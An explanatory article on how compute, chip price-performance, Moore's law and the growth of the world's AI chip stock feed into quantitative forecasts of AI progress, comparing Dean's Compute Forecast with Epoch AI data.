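# Moore's law, data-centre compute and its allocation as inputs to simulations of AI progress

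## How compute enters a simulation of AI progress

A simulation of AI progress is a quantitative model of how fast artificial intelligence will improve. Forecasters use such models to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, such as doing all the work of a professional programmer, and how quickly they will then advance to a higher level, a transition called takeoff. The usual inputs are computing power (compute), researchers and money. Compute gets the most attention, and forecasters' assumptions about it draw on the data-centre building boom and on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

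Most of these simulations work as a loop. The forecaster picks a starting year and a growth rate for each input. Money buys chips, some of which train new AI models while others run the experiments researchers use to find better training methods. More computation and better methods make the next model more capable, and the forecaster converts that gain into a level of ability with a rule fitted to past models. In many versions, the result feeds back into the inputs because more capable AI earns more money or does part of the research itself, so the next pass goes faster. Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, forecasters often run the loop thousands of times with different plausible values and report a spread of dates.

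Simulations of AI progress project compute more often than any other input, partly because it has tracked AI ability so well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, described it in May 2024 as "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have", and credited larger scale with about two-thirds of the previous decade's gains in language-model performance. Compute is also easier to measure than research talent, which has no good unit, because it can be estimated from chip sales, power contracts and buildings. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so satellite images and building permits show part of the supply well before it switches on.

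### The historical trend

Training compute is the amount of computation used to produce a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier models, defined here as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, the factor was 5.3 a year over the whole period but slowed to about 4.2 after 2018. The post-2018 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used enormous amounts of compute for their day. Including them lowers it to 3.3.

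Epoch AI summarised the growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year and checked that figure against known models. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4 times a year from there would give 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 in December 2023. The largest models of those months, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5 times a year since 2020.

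Extending that line is an unreliable way to forecast because the line combines several largely unrelated quantities, and some of them are close to their limits.

### Five factors

The compute behind a single training run breaks down like this:

**training compute = world stock × developer's share × fraction spent on training × run length × utilisation**

The world stock is the combined speed of all installed AI chips, in FLOP per second. Multiplying it by one developer's share, and then by the fraction of that share given to the run, gives the combined speed of the chips working on the model. Multiplying that speed by the length of the run gives the total number of operations. Chips never reach their advertised peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so the total is also multiplied by a utilisation factor.

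Regulators use the second half of the same calculation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of use and the average utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a model used 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

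Forecasters cannot count the chips in a future training run, so they have to estimate the number from the world's stock of chips. Dean (2025) did this for a series of fictional models in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. For the model in training from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean assumed that the world had the equivalent of 18 million H100s, that the leading company held 9 per cent of them, and that it used 40 per cent of its share for training. This gives the equivalent of 648,000 H100s. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, 30 per cent utilisation and 21 million seconds, the run uses roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which matches Dean's figure. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about an eighth as much, though developers now publish so little that the list could easily be missing a larger one.

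Each of the first three factors has a near neighbour, and swapping one for the other spoils the sum.

The stock is every chip installed at a given time, while additions are the chips that arrive in a year or a quarter. If the world has 10 million H100s, adds 10 million this year and adds another 10 million next year, the stock doubles and then grows by half, while additions stay flat. Chip sales and the stock can therefore grow at different rates, although the rates converge if sales keep growing at a steady pace. Chips also take time to install after they are sold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

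Owning chips is also different from using them. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a forecast based on ownership would assign almost no compute to two of the leading developers. The share in the formula therefore has to be a share of use. Even then, it is unclear exactly which chips to count as used by a developer. Cloud companies sell access to both developers' models on their own platforms, and a developer's total shifts by 10 to 25 per cent depending on whether the chips behind those sales are included.

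A single training run uses only part of a developer's compute. The developer also needs compute for experiments (experiment compute) and for running finished models (inference compute). Media reports summarised in *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's 2024 fleet was used for neither inference nor training runs. When a company's fleet grows fourfold, its largest training run grows fourfold only if that run's share of the fleet stays the same.

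### The H100 as a unit

Chips differ widely in performance, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak processing performance. Epoch AI uses the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Dean calculates training totals using its speed on 16-bit numbers, which is half as high. Using the wrong speed to convert a stock of H100e into FLOP therefore produces an error of a factor of two.

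A deeper problem is that a chip's usefulness depends on more than its peak arithmetic. To produce text, a language model must fetch its parameters and its record of the conversation from memory for every new word, and the speed of that transfer often limits how fast the model runs. Dean therefore uses memory bandwidth instead of H100e to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run at once. One hypothetical chip in that forecast equals 100 H100s by arithmetic and 200 by bandwidth.

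H100e can overstate or understate growth in useful capacity, depending on the period. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, which would make H100e overstate the growth. For the latest chips, H100e understates it. Using an index that also reflects memory and the links between chips, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, against 2.6 times for peak 8-bit compute. The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) says that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips equals eight H200s on this index. The index is also imperfect, since a GB300 running a real model, Kimi K3, reached only about half the predicted throughput.

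Useful output also depends on how chips are configured. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that sends the memory-heavy and arithmetic-heavy parts of a job to different chips, which raises useful output without changing any chip's peak FLOP per second. H100e is therefore a fair unit for training but a rough one for how many AI workers a data centre can run.

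### Growth multiplies, until a factor runs out

Training compute is the product of the five quantities, so its growth factor is the product of theirs. If the world stock triples in a year and a developer's share rises by a third, from 15 to 20 per cent, while the other quantities stay constant, training compute grows by 3 × 4/3, or fourfold. The example resembles Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, in which the world stock tripled and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled.

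Epoch AI imagines the top two companies starting with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and growing a third faster than the world total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. In the sixth year, the same arithmetic would give them 112 per cent. Their growth has to slow to that of the world's stock well before then, so a simulation that extends the fourfold trend assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that world chip production speeds up to compensate.

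The same is true of any input that is a fraction. A company that spends 40 per cent of its compute on training can raise that share by a factor of at most 2.5, and utilisation of 30 per cent can rise by a factor of at most about 3.3. These are one-time gains, so they cannot sustain a growth rate year after year.

Run length also has a limit, even though it isn't a fraction, and developers will probably reach that limit first. Epoch AI split the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer training (1.53). These multiply to about 3.6, a little under the 4.2 measured directly, because the data for each factor cover different models. By this split, longer training accounts for about a third of the growth. In a narrower sample of large language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training runs lengthened more slowly,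 by a factor of 1.4 a year.

Training runs have a best length, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may finish with a better model on the same day. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve by a factor *g* each year, and the model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of *L* years starts *L* years before that date, with chips and algorithms *g*^*L* times worse than those available at the end. Its value is therefore proportional to *L* / *g*^*L*, which is largest when *L* = 1 / ln *g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year and that the computation a dollar of hardware buys grows 1.35 times a year. This makes *g* about 4.05 and the best run length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months given uncertainty in the inputs. On trend, frontier runs reach the best length around May 2027, though any date from August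 2025 to September 2029 is consistent with the data.

This limit on run length is less strict than it looks, because developers can add new chips partway through a run, as Epoch AI concedes. It is also getting harder to say when a run begins, because Dean's later models come from further training of an existing model. But the formula still matters for simulations of fast progress, because it implies that faster software improvement shortens the best run length. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall below six months.

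If training runs stop getting longer, compute per run loses a factor of 1.4 in annual growth. Unless something replaces it, growth of 5 times a year falls to 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6. Developers can make up the difference by using more chips, but that requires faster growth in the stock of chips or in the share of it used for training.

### Effective compute

These quantities don't yet include better algorithms. Software efficiency is the amount of capability that a unit of computation yields, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, relative to a base year. If training compute grows by a factor of 4 a year and software efficiency by a factor of 3, which is Epoch AI's estimate, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 a year. After two years, a developer uses 16 times the FLOP with methods 9 times as efficient, which is equivalent to using 144 times the original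 compute with the original methods.

Many simulations use this figure for growth in effective compute, which depends heavily on the weaker of its two estimates, the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's range for that rate is 2 to 6 times a year, which alone puts annual growth in effective compute anywhere from 8 to 24 times. Multiplying the two estimates also assumes that better algorithms and more chips are interchangeable at every scale.

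### How firm the numbers are

The training compute of past models, chip sales and the length of past runs come closest to measurement, but their error bars are wide. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate from that figure ranges from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, because it depends on which chips draw the power. Future growth in the stock of compute, run length and software efficiency is extrapolated from past data, and those trends may not continue.

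The fraction spent on training and the utilisation rate are mostly judgement. Dean describes the sections on chip production and distribution as informed forecasts, but the one on how a company uses its chips as "a best guess". Dean's forecast puts utilisation at 30 per cent in one part and 40 per cent in another. Utilisation can also mean the share of a fleet that is busy at all, and guesses of that are rougher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's AI workloads and assumes that 20 per cent of the country's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. The article's range for that percentage, 10 to 30, would give totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

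Such errors matter far more in a growth rate than in a level. If training compute quadruples every year, a forecaster whose figure for today is off by a factor of two will misdate a compute milestone by six months. But over five years, growth of 4 times a year multiplies compute by 1,024, while growth of 3 times a year multiplies it by only 243. At the slower rate, making up the missing factor of four takes another 15 months.

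## Moore's law and the falling price of computation

The rate of chip improvement has the longest record of any growth rate in a simulation of AI progress, and forecasters have often taken it from Moore's law. Moore's law describes how many components fit on a chip, but a simulation requires the amount of computation that a chip performs or a dollar buys. Those quantities have kept pace with Moore's law only some of the time.

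### What Moore claimed

Moore's law began as an argument about cost. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and packaging. But beyond a certain number of components, so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at 50 components per chip. He observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015), Moore later said he had "blindly extrapolated" the trend.

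Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth in components per chip into factors to see which could last. The count had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that left less of the surface empty. Little empty surface was left, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from design. Larger chips and finer lines alone had doubled the count every 1.7 years, and Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The often-quoted figure of 18 months isn't in the paper.

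The Computer History Museum calls Moore's forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy because it became one of the principles that drove the industry.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip and doesn't guarantee that a chip with twice as many will run faster, cost less per calculation or use less energy. For about three decades, chips also improved in all of these ways because of a second regularity called Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If a chip maker halves every dimension of a transistor, the tiny switch from which chips are built, and also halves the voltage, four transistors fit where one did. Each switches twice as fast and draws a quarter of the power, so the same area of silicon does eight times as much computation without getting hotter.

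The voltage could not keep falling, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Chip makers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but running them all faster would have overheated it, so clock speeds stalled. Chip makers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, which helps only with work that can be split into parts.

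Coyle and Hampton compared benchmark scores for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. CPUs' speed on a single task improved more slowly after 2005, but the number of tasks they could finish in a given time kept rising at about the earlier rate until around 2015. Both measures improved more slowly than Moore's law throughout.

AI escaped much of this slowdown because neural networks mostly perform matrix multiplications, which a chip can split into many parts and work on at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), designed to draw images, have many small processors suited to this kind of work. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on forecasting, adopts a distinction between two lanes from the researchers Thompson and Spanuth. Applications with enough demand to justify specialised chips move into a fast lane, while everything else stays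 in a slow lane on CPUs.

### Eighty years of prices

Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys, can be measured without reference to transistors. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the costs and speeds of 253 devices with those of calculation by hand. Its unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds.

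No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus chained several together, starting with addition times and ending with software benchmarks. Errors can build up along such a chain, so he checked the index by having a Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer ran at 4.7 × 10^11 times human speed, against 4.1 × 10^11 in the chained index, which is close for a comparison across so many kinds of machine.

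Adjusted for inflation, the price of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between the era of hand calculation and 2006. Nearly all of that fall came after about 1944. Moore's law can explain only part of it, because the fall was well under way before the first integrated circuit, when computers were built from vacuum tubes and then from separate transistors.

Coyle and Hampton extended the record to 2022 for CPUs and GPUs. Their rates are easy to misread because they use base-10 logarithms, while Nordhaus uses natural ones. Their figure of about 8 per cent a year for GPUs after 2015 means that a dollar bought 1.21 times as much computation each year as the year before. The table shows the rates from both studies as ordinary growth factors, along with Epoch AI's latest estimate for AI chips.

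| Period | Hardware | Growth in computation per dollar, per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Computers | 1.57× | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–65 | Computers | 1.53× | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–75 | Computers | 1.44× | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–85 | Computers | 1.24× | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–95 | Computers | 2.10× | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.84× | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
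| 2000–05 | CPUs | 1.57× | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2005–15 | CPUs | 1.23× | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–22 | CPUs | 1.03× | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–15 | GPUs | 1.39× | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–22 | GPUs | 1.21× | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–25 | AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Nordhaus priced whole computers and the later studies priced chips. The CPU figures also average four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computation rose after 2015. Even so, the price of computation has clearly never fallen at a constant rate for long. At the pace of 1975–85, computation becomes about 9 times cheaper in ten years, compared with about 1,700 times at the pace of the following decade.

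### The effort behind a steady rate

Maintaining a steady rate can also take growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the study, puts the decline in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

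Economic historians usually take such a result to mean that ideas are running out, but it matters more here for what it implies about forecasts. If the industry had frozen its research staff when density was doubling every two years, the measured decline in productivity would have made each doubling take about 15 per cent longer than the one before. After five more doublings, the next would have taken almost four years. A model that assumes a constant rate of improvement therefore assumes that research effort keeps growing by about 7 per cent a year. This assumption is easy to accept for a forecast that ends in 2030, but a forecast that runs to 2060 requires research effort to reach about ten times today's level. AI systems might supply some of that effort.

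Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether the measured rise in research effort should surprise economists, though it doesn't dispute the rise itself. Chips had gone through some 25 doublings since the early 1970s, making them more than 30 million times as dense, and it would be odd if the next doubling were as easy as the first. The commentary argues that exponential growth isn't the natural default just because it is convenient to write into a model. This gives forecasters another reason to be careful with constant growth rates.

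### Forecasts from the brain

The first people to date advanced AI from hardware trends estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extended the trend in operations per dollar to find the year when a machine of that speed would become affordable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces a later forecasting model, traces the method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 1988 Moravec predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can, would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, each predicted the late 2020s.

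The method's one real strength is that large errors in the brain estimate cause only moderate errors in the date. If the brain needs ten times as much computation as the forecaster thought, the machine arrives 3.3 doublings late. That is a little over three years if price-performance doubles every year, or about eight if it doubles every two and a half. The method's weakness is that it assumes the only thing missing is enough computing power.

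*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits these forecasts with "a surprisingly good track record" compared with what most people at the time would have said. Moravec's first date was wrong, and the second is still open. The late 2020s look plausible, but AI has not reached human level in every area. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation tried six models, including two of the strongest, on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

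If Kurzweil and Legg turn out to be right, it may be partly by luck. Someone in 2000 who extended the current price trend to 2025 would have expected computation to become about 4 million times cheaper. Combining the later rates in the table gives a factor of about 3,000. This calculation leaves out the further jump that came when AI work moved from CPUs to GPUs and began using lower-precision numbers. But much of the computing power behind current AI came from companies spending billions of dollars on it, which a forecast based on price alone would have missed.

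### How fast AI chips improve now

The growth rate for current AI chips depends on which chips a forecaster counts and what performance is divided by. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 36 per cent a year. AI developers tend to buy the best chips available, so their hardware improves faster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that performance per chip in the ten leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate for AI chips since 2015.

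Better chips also cost more, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly. Over the long run it has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is growth of 1.32 times a year. The newest estimate, shown in the table, is higher at 1.49 times a year, with a plausible range of 1.36 to 1.66. Epoch AI calculated it by adding up the peak performance of all the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, across 24 AI chip models, and dividing the total by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Chips that sold in larger numbers therefore count for more.

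Growth was very uneven around that average. Price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters of data with one big changeover in the middle are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. A longer comparison gives the same rate, however. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective, or 1.49 times a year over nine years. But the P100 predates Nvidia's tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to matrix arithmetic, so the comparison includes a one-time gain from introducing them.

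Chips from different companies are hard to compare on price. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much, and Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much. Google and Amazon designed their chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturers, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit. An outside customer who rents a TPU would see much less of the advantage.

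The energy efficiency of leading chips, measured as computation per watt, has improved by about 40 per cent a year, doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's 2026 overview repeats the 40 per cent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29 per cent a year. Pilz and colleagues found 34 per cent a year for whole supercomputers. The estimates therefore range from about 30 to 40 per cent a year. Since price-performance has risen at a similar pace, a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it used to.

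Some of the growth in raw speed comes from shorter number formats. A chip stores each number as a string of bits, and Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes that longer strings are more precise but take more memory and processing. As a rule of thumb, halving the length doubles the speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which by that rule makes chips four to eight times as fast. Spread over a decade, that is a gain of 15 to 23 per cent a year.

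The 1.49 estimate leaves this effect out because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers gets the same result as before. Counts of operations per second include the gain, so a forecaster who extends such a count into the 2030s assumes that numbers will keep getting shorter.

### Physical limits

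Hardware progress will probably slow. Epoch AI finds little or no room for further gains from reducing numerical precision below 4 bits, and other sources of improvement face limits too. Chip makers already work close to the scale of individual atoms, so transistors cannot keep shrinking for many more decades. Heat has limited clock speeds since the end of Dennard scaling. The move from CPUs to GPUs gave AI a large boost, but it has already happened. The research effort needed for each doubling is also rising.

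Optimists answer that the industry has used up its sources of improvement before and found others. When Moore's design gains ran out in the 1970s, the doubling slowed but continued, and Nordhaus's prices kept falling as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to microprocessors. *Transformative AI and Compute* names optical and quantum computing as possible successors to today's chips. A nearer candidate is IBM's new stacked-transistor design, which could add 10 to 15 years to the chip roadmap, according to *The chips under your AI features just got political*, a newsletter from the design company ZURB. Even if it does, the rate of improvement isn't guaranteed, and the record includes slow decades such as 1975–85.

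Further specialisation might help. Bitcoin miners use chips that perform a single calculation orders of magnitude more efficiently than general-purpose hardware. AI has no equivalent single calculation, and a chip designed specifically for one type of model loses its value if developers switch to another. *Transformative AI and Compute* suggests that model designs might stabilise, in which case chips could become much more specialised.

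Chips can get cheaper even after they stop getting better. When a design stays current for ten years instead of two, its maker can spread the development cost over far more units and has time to refine production. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines included a factor of eight from such savings. Lower profit margins could also reduce prices somewhat, as the gap between Google's costs and Nvidia's prices suggests. These savings are finite, so they can delay but not prevent a slowdown in price-performance.

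Price-performance growth in AI chips has not slowed so far, and the newest data suggest that, if anything, it has sped up. Recent rates are a reasonable guide for forecasting the next few years. A simulation that runs for decades should let this growth rate decline and treat the date and speed of the decline as unknown.

### Better chips or more chips

The effect of a slowdown would depend on how much of the growth in compute comes from better chips. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, and performance per chip grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the developer needs 4 / 1.6, or 2.5, times as many chips each year.

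Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are best measured in doublings. Quadrupling is two doublings and a factor of 1.6 is 0.68 of a doubling, so better chips supply 34 per cent of the growth and a larger number of chips supplies the other 66 per cent. For the supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, performance grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year, and better chips supplied about half of that growth. Chips improve at the same pace for everyone, so a developer whose compute grows faster has to get a larger share of that growth by buying more chips.

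Better chips also cost more, so some of the improvement per chip comes from higher spending. Hardware progress multiplies the compute the developer gets per dollar by 1.49, so the developer must multiply its spending by 4 / 1.49, or about 2.7. Hardware progress then supplies 29 per cent of the growth, or between 22 and 37 per cent across Epoch AI's range.

Figures for training runs support this split. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5 times a year and the cost of training 3.5 times, which leaves a factor of 1.43 for cheaper computation. Figures for company spending fit the split less neatly. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples every year and that Anthropic's quadruples. If computation per dollar grew 1.49 times a year, their compute would grow 4.5 and 6 times a year. But both companies mostly rent their chips, and rents may not fall as fast as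 the price of performance.

Simulations are more sensitive to the assumed growth in spending than to the assumed growth in price-performance. At a fourfold yearly rate, the compute a developer buys each year grows a thousandfold in five years. If price-performance grew by its long-run factor of 1.32 a year instead of 1.49, while spending kept growing as before, the same increase would take five and a half years. It would take seven years if chips stopped improving altogether, and more than 17 if chips kept improving but spending stopped growing.

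## How fast the world's stock of AI chips grows

Developers can only buy the chips that factories make, so spending can increase compute only as fast as chip production expands. A forecaster can estimate future production by extending the past trend or by estimating how much each part of the supply chain can grow. Dean's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, uses the second method, and it can now be checked against more than a year of data.

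### Dean's supply forecast

Dean expected the world's compute stock to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. That figure combines growth in the computation each square millimetre of chip performs with growth in the number of square millimetres the industry can produce.

Dean measured performance per unit of chip area because a chip can also get faster by getting bigger, and a bigger chip uses more factory capacity. Nvidia's Rubin, which Dean expected to be the standard chip by 2027, would be six times as fast as an H100 but contain about 2.4 times as much silicon, so its performance per unit of area would be 2.5 times as high. Over three years, that is growth of 1.35 times a year, the same as the historical trend.

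The amount of silicon depends on three manufacturing steps. Factories called fabs etch logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, onto silicon discs called wafers. Memory makers stack chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic. Advanced packaging then joins the two with very dense wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the wafers and does most of the packaging. Every AI chip needs all three steps, so the one that expands most slowly limits how fast chip output can grow.

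Dean thought packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would grow the slowest. Both had reportedly grown 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging only 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, projected the same growth in demand. Dean guessed that both would exceed those figures and double every year. But newer chips are harder to package, and newer memory stacks have 12 or 16 layers instead of 8. Dean divided by 1.2 to allow for this, which gives about 1.65. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 2.23, which Dean rounded up.

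Wafers looked plentiful by comparison. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the output of TSMC's most advanced production lines, the 5- and 3-nanometre ones, which sometimes ran at only 70 per cent of capacity. Phones and computers used most of the rest, so AI chip production could grow for years by taking over other customers' share of capacity. Dean calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 per cent of the lines by 2027. Four doublings from 3 per cent give 48 per cent, but that is still within the lines' capacity. Dean expected wafer supply to limit growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027.

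| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Output in the year (millions of H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (millions of H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power for the whole stock (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

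The 2027 column is slightly above trend because Dean assumed that AI would by then be helping to design specialised chips.

### The forecast against the data

The forecast put the stock at 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which 12 to 16 million were operating. Dean's stock is essentially cumulative production, so sales are the closer match, and the forecast was about 10 per cent below Epoch's sales estimate. But Dean also divides the 18 million among companies and training runs as if every chip were already operating, and 18 million is 12.5 to 50 per cent above Epoch's estimate of operating chips.

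Dean's forecast for the size of the stock was close partly because its starting point was too high and its growth rate too low, and the two errors cancelled. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies a starting point of roughly 7 million. Dean started from 8.5 million and expected the stock to little more than double. Some of the gap between the starting points dates from 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for that year total 1.1 million H100e from Nvidia and 0.2 million from Google, though they leave out the smaller makers. Dean assumed 1.2 million from Nvidia and 0.8 million from everyone else.

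Output grew 2.7 times in 2025, faster than the 2.2 times Dean forecast. The guesses about packaging and memory were good. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion, so both roughly doubled. A doubling multiplied by 1.35 gives the measured 2.7, so the mistake may have been the penalty for difficulty. The match could also be a coincidence, since 2025 was the year of the switch to Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips, and the HBM figures are in dollars.

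Growth stayed fast in 2026. Manufacturers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports 2.6-fold growth over the following year, which brings the total to about 31 million by mid-2026. The total would pass Dean's 40 million for the end of 2026 even if sales held steady for the rest of the year, and they appear to be rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to rise by another 30 per cent in its next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026).

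The stock is growing faster than the roughly 2.2-fold a year needed to get from 31 million to Dean's 100 million by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters' own review of the first year, reports that compute growth was "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the size of the largest training run. The scenario's quantitative predictions as a whole were coming true at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted speed.

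### What the chip counts measure

These numbers are comparable only if an H100e means the same thing in each. Dean multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers. The two measures usually agree.

Confusing H100e with physical chips is a more serious risk. Epoch AI also estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025. This matches the H100e count only because the average chip sold up to then was about as powerful as an H100. The two counts are already diverging, since the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were worth about 2.5 H100e each.

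Epoch AI's often-quoted doubling time of nine months describes the compute sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The total stock kept growing faster than that for a while because of the earlier surge in sales, but its growth has been falling towards the same rate. Epoch AI sees hints that sales growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips, which Nvidia had not begun to record by July 2026.

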